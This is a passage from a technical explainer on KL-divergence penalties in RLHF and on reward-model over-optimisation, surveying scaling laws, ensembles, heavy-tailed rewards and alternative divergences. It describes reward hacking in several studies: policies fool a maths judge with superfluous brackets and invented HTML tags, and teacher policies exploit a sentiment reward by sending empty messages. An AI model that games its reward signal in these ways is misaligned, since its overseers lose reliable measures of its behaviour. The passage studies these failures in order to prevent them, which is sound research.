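The team also tested a version based on the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of image features, and one that only rewards perceptual differences between the policy's images, measured by the DreamSim network. The table compares models when they first reached a GenEval score of 0.96, averaged over three runs. Drift is the Fréchet distance from the original model's images, so lower is better.

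| Method | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RAM, β = 2 | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| RAM with the MMD term | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| RAM with the Fréchet term | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| RAM with the DreamSim term | 114.5 | 0.225 |

RAM alone reached 0.96 in all three runs only at β = 2, so no other penalty setting was available for comparison. Each added term reduced drift and increased diversity. The DreamSim term increased diversity most, by 29%, but it rewards something closely related to the diversity score. It recovered only about 40% of the diversity that RAM had lost.

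On the text-rendering task, drift was 136.8 with the best RAM setting, 124.9 with the MMD term and 121.5 with the Fréchet term. The DreamSim term left drift almost unchanged and increased diversity by 17%. The extra terms made each training step 3–9% longer, but training usually needed more steps to reach the same score.

The MMD version needs no separate image-recognition network and uses only eight reference images per prompt, yet it reduced drift about as much as the Fréchet version. Engineers have to choose the new term's weight together with β. Because the term pulls outputs towards those of the reference model, it preserves that model's biases as well as its variety.

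## How much over-optimisation does the penalty prevent in experiments?

In the DNA and image experiments, penalised training beat unpenalised training at one or a few settings. Those comparisons don't show how far a policy can move before the genuine reward starts to fall, or whether the penalty achieves anything that stopping the run early would not. Answering these questions requires measuring the genuine reward many times during training, for many estimators, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of people, and several later teams have copied the design.

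### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. The team treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained estimators with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each frozen estimator and tracked the gold score, scaled so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the scores had a variance of 1.

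This setup measures how far the estimator departs from its labels, but not how well those labels reflect what people want. For example, it doesn't reproduce the error of a human labeller who picks an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to be similar, so an estimator may match a gold model more closely than it would match people.

### Best-of-n sampling

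The team optimised against each estimator separately with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n involves no training. The reference model writes n answers to a prompt, the estimator scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The divergence of best-of-n from the reference has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the reference's answers that score lower than answer x, and assume that no two answers tie. For x to win, the other n − 1 answers must all score lower, so best-of-n produces x n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the reference does. With n = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as common and one at the median half as common. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers gives

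KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. It grows so slowly with n that best-of-n requires a lot of compute long before it moves far from the reference.

### The fitted curves

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the estimated reward kept rising. Writing d for √KL(p || p_ref), Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

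R(d) = d (a − b d) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a describes how quickly the genuine reward improves at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and other direct methods.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, a − b log d − b = 0, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1, where the gold score is bd.

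Invented coefficients can illustrate the formulas. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves that peak to 20 nats, so a modest improvement in the estimator can greatly extend the safe range, and a divergence limit chosen for one estimator may be badly wrong for another.

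The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, whose results the formula predicted well. The reinforcement learning formula has less support. The team chose it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, and it has an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right.

Random error in the estimator can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the estimated reward is the genuine reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with higher estimates then adds half a point of genuine reward for every point of estimated reward, so genuine reward never falls, however far the selection goes. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the estimator's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the labelled pairs, so the estimator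 keeps rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

### Larger estimators, more labels and larger policies

Larger estimators gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, the same a worked for every estimator size, while b fell smoothly as the estimator grew. A larger estimator therefore weakened over-optimisation without changing the initial rate of improvement.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, estimators of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Larger estimators needed just as many comparisons as smaller ones before they began to improve, but the team warn that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to this setup.

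A larger policy was no better at exploiting the estimator. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between estimated and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and labels say nothing about the rest. The best of m normal draws is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the labels limit the possible gain. The divergence K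 from the reference limits it as well, and together the two give

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference can't raise this ceiling. If p is 0.01, that point is at 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million. Ten times as many labels therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

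To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and estimators with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each estimator, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest estimator, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For this estimator, the data therefore show that returns diminish sharply but don't determine the exact formula. The evidence for √log M over log M was stronger with the two larger estimators.

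The law fitted about as well when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the tilted distribution, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 answers. The reweighted distribution is close to the exact optimum of the penalised objective, so the dependence on labels doesn't come from best-of-n or from an imperfect training algorithm. However, reweighting 8,192 samples can't produce a divergence above 9 nats, and reinforcement learning often produces much larger ones. The team leave training actual policies and using human preferences to future work.

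### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues ran all the reinforcement learning experiments described so far without a KL penalty. They tested several penalty strengths separately, using a policy and an estimator with 1.2 billion parameters each. When they plotted the gold score against the divergence from the starting model, every run followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on that curve but didn't raise the curve. Stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have given the same gold score.

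In these runs, the penalty raised the estimated reward at a given divergence and so widened the gap between the estimated and genuine rewards. The higher estimated reward is expected in theory, because the tilted distribution has the highest average estimated reward of all policies at its distance from the reference. There is no similar guarantee for the genuine reward.

Even if this always held, the penalty could still be convenient, because a penalised policy settles and so it matters less exactly when training ends. But choosing β, like choosing when to stop, still requires some measure of the true reward.

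The team had seen signs that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings, most of which they left at their defaults. PPO's clipping also indirectly slows the policy's drift from the starting model, even in runs without a KL penalty. The team could not explain why clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

More recent experiments found a larger benefit from the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. They used the win rate on training prompts to stop every run early, and tuned the strength of each kind of regularisation. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's answers to reference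 answers.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Early stopping and KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Early stopping, KL penalty and reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Early stopping and gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Adding the penalty to early stopping raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points, so early stopping alone was not an adequate substitute for the penalty here. One possible reason is that Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, which reduces their version of GRPO to plain REINFORCE with a baseline, without the restraint that PPO's clipping provides over repeated updates. They also compared the best result of each method rather than results at equal divergence, so the table doesn't directly show whether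 the penalty raises the win rate at a given divergence. Tuning β gave the penalised method more attempts at a good result, and only the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment used more than one starting model and reward model.

A separate experiment on Reddit summaries does compare policies at equal divergence, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Periodically resetting the reference to the current policy gave a higher gold score than any fixed β at a comparable divergence. The win rate against reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with the best fixed penalty. In theory, repeated resets lead to the same optimum as a smaller β, so the difference must come from the path training takes through the space of policies. A policy's divergence therefore doesn't determine its genuine reward, even with a single algorithm.

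Ackermann and colleagues explain this in terms of sharp peaks in the estimated reward. If similar answers deserve similar rewards, an answer that scores far higher than its close neighbours is probably overrated. After each reset, once the reward had stabilised, the gradient shrank, the policy moved to flatter regions, and the estimator became more accurate on the policy's answers. Gradient regularisation (the last row of the table) directly encourages the policy to move to flatter regions by penalising the squared length of the gradient, and it needs no reference model. The supporting theory assumes continuous outputs with a measure of distance between them, which text doesn't naturally have. Gradient regularisation also doesn't protect against a broad region of overrated answers.

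The penalty matters most when the estimator is easy to fool. In another experiment, a small language model was given the correct answer to each school maths problem and scored the policy's solution from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty it rose to 55.5%, and with gradient regularisation to 67.8%. Unregularised policies fooled the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. A smaller policy's true accuracy peaked early in training before declining, so early stopping would have avoided some of the decline if true accuracy was being measured during training.

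### Why the divergence is a crude measure

In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning diverged much further from the initial model than best-of-n did before reaching the same gold score, and also before over-optimising. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows only with log n. When the gold score was plotted against the estimated reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

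Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing how hard different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy increase it without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. For example, if a policy starts every answer with a phrase that the reference uses 1% of the time, its divergence is at least 4.6 nats, about the same as from choosing the best of 270 answers. Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while increasing divergence only slightly.

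The same weakness limits the penalty as a safeguard. It penalises distance from the reference, but over-optimisation depends on whether the reward model is accurate on the policy's answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared several penalty strengths with a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of answers on which the reward model was trained. With the KL penalty, the gold score rose consistently only near the starting model. The other method avoided over-optimisation at larger divergences, which suggests that the reward model was still accurate on some distant answers and inaccurate on some nearer ones. A distance limit strict enough to exclude the answers it misjudges also excludes good answers further away.

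*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a KL limit reduces the set of available policies, but training still maximises the flawed reward within that set. The paper argues for correcting the reward instead.

### Combining several estimators

One way to correct the reward is to train several estimators and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a Pythia policy with 1.4 billion parameters. In some experiments they deliberately reversed 25% of the labels, to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five estimators on the same data, changing only the random initial values of the final layer and the order of the examples, and combined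 their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how much disagreement counts.

Suppose the estimators score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, because one estimator overrates it. The second ranks higher if we use the lowest score, 1.5 to 1, or if we subtract λ times the variance from the mean with λ = 0.5, 1.5 to 0.

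Best-of-n sampling showed no over-optimisation, even at n = 12,500, when it used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty. It did over-optimise when it used the ensemble's mean score and the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single estimators by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single estimator and noisy labels, preventing over-optimisation required β = 0.2, twenty times as much, and that penalty removed a significant part of the improvement. The ensemble lowers the scores of doubtful answers, so a weak KL penalty is enough to control the remaining errors.

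An ensemble can detect an error only if its members' scores differ. Coste and colleagues gave all five estimators the same pretrained model and the same labels, so if the labels favour long answers, all five are likely to learn to favour them too. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) notes Eisenstein and colleagues' earlier finding that ensembles work better when each member is pretrained separately, which takes far more computation. The paper instead gives one shared network several output layers and uses the lowest score. This takes less computation, but sharing more of the network also makes shared mistakes more likely.

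### Continuing a run after its peak

Early stopping gives up any improvement that a longer run might have brought. If the penalty prevented over-optimisation, engineers could keep training past the point where an unpenalised run starts to deteriorate. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems using DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL term. A program checked the answers, so the policy had no learned reward model to exploit. Even so, the training reward kept rising while accuracy on AIME24, the 2024 problems from a difficult American school competition, peaked and then fell. The policy was learning habits that worked on the training problems but not on new ones.

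They went back to the checkpoint with the highest AIME24 accuracy, made it the reference, and resumed training with different penalties:

- With no penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately.
- With β = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy improved briefly and then collapsed. The penalty only delayed the decline.
- With β = 1, accuracy remained stable but stopped improving.

None of these values gave lasting improvement. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate rapidly, so the choice of reference doesn't seem to be the cause.

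Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence, because reverse KL only lightly penalises the policy for dropping the reference's answers. If the reference solves a problem by ten equally common methods and the policy keeps only one, the reverse KL is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The policy can therefore settle on a few shortcuts and lose methods that work better on new problems. With a large β, the penalty limits all changes alike, including useful ones.

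Their measurements after 100 further steps fit this account. Increasing β reduced the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL, which rises when the policy drops the reference's answers, fell much more slowly. However, the main runs used k3 as a loss, which follows a token-level forward KL rather than the reverse KL proposed as the cause of the failure. The team repeated the training with k2, which follows the reverse KL more closely, and saw the same pattern of delayed collapse at small β and stagnation at β = 1. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the choice of estimate, but there is weaker evidence that the direction of the divergence causes it.

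Their own method, ARMOR, preserves the reference's solutions by training on them. Each group of 16 answers includes one correct answer sampled from the reference, which increases the compute needed for sampling by about 25%. ARMOR also optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference, and periodically updates the reference. Over 200 further steps, AIME24 accuracy rose from 37.1% to 43.0%. The team chose the checkpoint by its AIME24 score, which biases that figure upward, but accuracy on the 2025 competition also rose, from 15.2% to 18.1%. Adding the reference's correct answers stopped the collapse even without the mixture.

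## When does the penalty fail even if optimisation is perfect?

When a policy gets worse in an experiment, the objective may be wrong or training may have missed the optimum. Theorists can rule out the second cause by assuming that training finds the optimum. The penalty can still fail. The reward estimator may occasionally make enormous errors, or the reference policy may only imitate the behaviour people trust. Small changes in an agent's actions may lead to very different situations, and the optimum may have little variety.

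### Rare but enormous errors

The tilted distribution exists only if Z, the average of exp(r(x)/β) under the reference, is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, for which Z is infinite at every β. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a.

Suppose the reference's score exceeds t with probability t⁻², for any t above 1. The scores above t then average 2t. Now construct a policy that makes all these high-scoring outputs more common by the same factor, until their total probability is 10/t, and scales everything else down slightly. The high scores contribute 10/t × 2t = 20 to the mean, so the mean rises by about 20 whatever the value of t. With q = t⁻² and α = 10/t, the divergence from the reference is

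α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log( (1 − α)/(1 − q) ).

| Threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Rise in mean score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | about 20 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | about 20 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0001 | about 20 | 0.001 |

Replacing 10 with a larger number raises the average reward further, and the KL divergence still shrinks to zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, some policy reaches any chosen average reward at any KL divergence above zero. The proof carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text.

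At t = 1,000, the policy behaves like the reference on 99% of its samples. If the huge scores are errors and the genuine reward is not heavy-tailed, the estimated reward rises sharply while the genuine reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Light-tailed rewards behave very differently. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean by m costs at least m²/2 nats, so a rise of 20 costs 200. There is also a theorem in the penalty's favour. Suppose the estimated reward is the genuine reward g plus a light-tailed error e that is independent of g. Since

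exp( (g + e)/β ) = exp(g/β) × exp(e/β),

tilting by the estimated reward tilts g and e separately. The genuine reward ends up with the same distribution as if the estimator had made no errors. As β falls, its average therefore keeps rising, without limit if g has no maximum. (This short proof needs Z to be finite at every β.)

Independence is a demanding assumption, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of genuine reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which g is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when g lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs with large errors, whose genuine reward can't exceed 1. (The paper gives the limit of the average genuine reward as 0, but the calculation gives 1. Either way, it stops rising.)

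To find out which case applies in practice, the team scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores were consistent with light tails, although Starling's results on random strings were ambiguous. The team then searched for texts with extreme scores. The highest-scoring text reached 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

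Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain over-optimisation in these models. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on the true reward. They can't rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's unpublished reward models or in texts their search missed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its scores always have a maximum. The theorem therefore applies only if the scores look heavy-tailed up to very large values. It also shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. At t = 1,000, the reference produces a suitable output once in a million samples, so a method that learns from samples might never draw one.

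A bounded reward removes the problem. If all scores lie within a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average score to B√(KL/2), which goes to zero as the divergence does. The bound is a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Bounding the reward also doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, which occurs in the four-output example even though no score exceeds 5.

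### A reference that only imitates

The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, but people may want it to stay close to behaviour they trust, such as that of the writers whose text the reference learned to predict. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can't guarantee this.

Suppose a trusted person never does a certain thing, but a reference model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the person to the model is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. If a policy does that thing 5% of the time, its divergence from the model is 0.04 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Imitation training makes KL(person || reference) small and the penalty makes KL(policy || reference) small, but neither limits KL(policy || person).

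The problem is worse for long sequences of actions. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor spreads its probability over several hypotheses about what the person would do. Suppose it gives weight w to the hypothesis that the person will follow some odd rule from now on. The reference's probability for any sequence of actions is then at least w times the probability under that hypothesis. A policy that follows the rule therefore has a total divergence of at most log(1/w), however many actions it takes. If w is 0.001, that is at most 6.9 nats. After a few odd actions, the reference gives a high probability to further actions that follow the rule, so continuing adds almost nothing to the divergence.

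Cohen and colleagues apply this to Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. It gives each one a weight of about 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that expresses it. A rule such as "once this event has happened, maximise the reward" has a short program if the event and the reward are simple to describe. Until the event happens, the rule makes the same predictions as competing hypotheses, so no data can count against it. After the event, some policy therefore earns nearly the maximum reward at a small total divergence, even if the people in the training data would never act that way.

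More training data barely helps, because it can only raise the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. The paper proves that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, both as the reference and as a student in conversation with the policy, which played the teacher. The teacher's reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, scored by a small classifier. The team built the policy so that its total KL divergence from the reference could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, instead of choosing β.

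The trained teachers often sent empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after those Mixtral itself gave further empty messages a high probability. With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward.

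GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly stayed silent. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was more than 10 nats from the human data, although it was within 10 nats of the model trained on that data.

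In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silences were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. A low average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that the penalty is preventing silences.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can switch to a simple behaviour that the reference rarely produces, with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple or dangerous. The reward was also a poor description of good teaching. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and real language models only loosely resemble it.

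Cohen and colleagues advise against replacing KL with total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, because they prove that limiting it would make only reward-maximising actions more likely, even with a perfect reference. They propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, this reference never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does, so the policy's divergence from the person can't exceed its divergence from the reference. The reference's probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this reference well for a large language model.

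### Similar actions can lead to different situations

For an agent that acts many times, such as a program that controls an insulin pump, KL penalties usually compare the policy's actions with the reference's in each situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that this can miss the changes that matter most. In their diabetes simulation, the estimated reward included the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference took similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

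They propose comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps usually counting for less. In the insulin example, the two policies have similar action probabilities but very different occupancy measures.

The weakness depends on whether the penalty sums or averages the divergence across steps. A divergence of 0.01 nats per step looks negligible, but it adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps. The total over an episode limits how much the distribution of situations can change, but the average per step does not. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward in general.

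The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, because each prompt leads to one choice of text. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models over many turns of conversation or with tools.

### KL is too weak where data are thin

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(p || p_ref) = E_p[ p(x)/p_ref(x) − 1 ].

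KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio minus one. An output that has become 100 times more common contributes 4.6 to the first average and 99 to the second. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence needed to raise the mean by 20 shrank to almost nothing, but the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 for every t.

Their guarantee assumes that the estimated and genuine rewards have a positive correlation c on the reference's outputs. Let Δr and Δg be the changes in average estimated and genuine reward as the policy moves away from the reference, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

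Δg ≥ (1/c) [ Δr − √( (1 − c²) χ² ) ].

For an agent, the divergence is between occupancy measures. If the right-hand side is positive, the genuine reward must have risen. This suggests maximising the average estimated reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the estimated reward times √(1 − c²). The penalty can be weaker when c, the correlation between the estimated and genuine rewards, is higher.

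The four-output example shows how the bound works. The correlation under the reference is 0.75, which makes λ about 0.58. The optimum with this penalty never produces A. It produces B with probability 0.155, C with probability 0.711 and D with probability 0.134. The table compares it with two optima under the KL penalty.

| Optimum | Probability of D | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed change in mean genuine reward | Actual change |
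|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.58 | at least +0.16 | +0.19 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.353 | 1.19 | 12.2 | at least −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.134 | 1.18 | 3.5 | at least +0.50 | +0.77 |

The last two policies are almost equally far from the reference in KL, but one is worse than the reference and the other is much better. Under a KL penalty, an output's probability grows exponentially with its score. Under a chi-squared penalty, the ratio p(x)/p_ref(x) grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold. A single huge error in the score therefore does less damage, but outputs below the threshold get zero probability, including A, which made up half the reference's output. The calculation also uses the correlation between the score and the genuine reward, which engineers would have to estimate from labelled examples.

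Laidlaw and colleagues tested these ideas in five environments. They couldn't calculate occupancy measures directly, so they estimated the divergence from the output of a network trained to distinguish the policy's situations and actions from the reference's. The table shows the median genuine reward over five runs for four of the environments, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF |
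|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | equivalent to actions |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | equivalent to actions |

In glucose control, penalties on occupancy measures did much better than penalties on actions, which gave no improvement over the reference policy. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. In RLHF, their results differ by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), although the chi-squared runs varied less. The RLHF experiment used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, and choosing the best penalty strength required access to that score.

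Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind ARMOR, reach the same divergence from a different starting point in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They assume that the estimator's errors come from too few comparisons of certain answers, and ask how many comparisons a method needs to find a good policy.

Whether the penalty fails depends on the coverage coefficient, E_p[p(x)/p_ref(x)], which equals 1 + χ². It measures how thinly the reference's samples cover a policy's outputs. In the four-output example, it is 5.3 for a policy that always produces C and 100 for one that always produces D. For methods without enough caution about uncertain rewards, the number of comparisons needed generally grows with the largest coefficient among all available policies. The data must therefore cover D well, even if the goal is only to match the policy that always produces C.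 Earlier work proved results of this kind for PPO and DPO with a simple class of policies. With a chi-squared penalty, the number of comparisons needed grows with the target policy's coefficient instead, so poor coverage of D matters much less.

Huang and colleagues turn this into χPO, a one-line change to DPO. The method combines the chi-squared and KL penalties, so the implicit reward changes from β log(p/p_ref) to

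β [ p/p_ref + log(p/p_ref) ].

Suppose β is 0.1, the implicit rewards of two answers should differ by 1, and the rejected answer keeps its reference probability. DPO then has to raise the preferred answer's probability to about 22,000 times its reference value, while χPO has to raise it to only about 8.8 times that value. The new term, p/p_ref, restrains increases much more than decreases because it becomes negligible when an answer's probability falls far below its reference value.

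The guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can give the same guarantee for preferences in general, where people may prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. In practice, the ratio can also become enormous for long answers, because it is a product over all the tokens and modest changes to each token's probability compound. A few samples can then dominate the estimated penalty.

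### The optimum may have little variety

A perfect estimator would remove every problem described so far except the imitation of trusted behaviour. The optimum could still lack diversity, because the ratio formula multiplies two outputs' relative probability under the reference by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw two conclusions about the optimum in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When β is small, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, their example of weak regularisation, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.01 more, the optimum makes it about 22,000 times as likely as the other. When two answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. For example,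 if the reference solves a problem by one correct method 99 times as often as by another, so does the optimum.

The optimum gives positive probability to everything the reference can produce, but that probability can be too small to matter. In the four-output example at β = 0.25, A's probability falls from one half to about one in ten million. Some papers claim that the penalty prevents collapse, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) bases this claim on the optimum's positive probabilities, which are not enough to support it.

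A forward-KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety either, because its optimum also concentrates on the best output when β is small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that the best strategy receives at least 1 − ε of the probability once its lead over the others reaches β(1 − q)/ε, where q is its probability under the reference. If q is 0.1, a lead of 90β is enough to give it 99% of the probability, compared with 6.8β under reverse KL.

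*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses "forward KL" to mean the divergence from the tilted distribution to the policy, not from the reference to the policy. It describes forward KL as the ideal way to cover every good type of answer, which seems to contradict the argument here, but minimising that divergence only makes the policy cover what the tilted distribution covers. If the tilted distribution contains only one kind of answer, minimising the divergence won't add others.

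GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward. Two outputs are equally probable at the optimum if the difference in their rewards exactly offsets the difference in their reference probabilities. Their method, MARA, picks a good output that is common under the reference as an anchor, and gives every other good output x the reward

r(anchor) + β log( p_ref(anchor) / p_ref(x) ).

Suppose β is 0.1 and two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.003. MARA leaves the common answer's reward at 1 and raises the rare one's to 1.46, which makes them equally likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models and on a model that designs molecules, and report more diversity with no loss of quality. It worked with both forward and reverse KL penalties.

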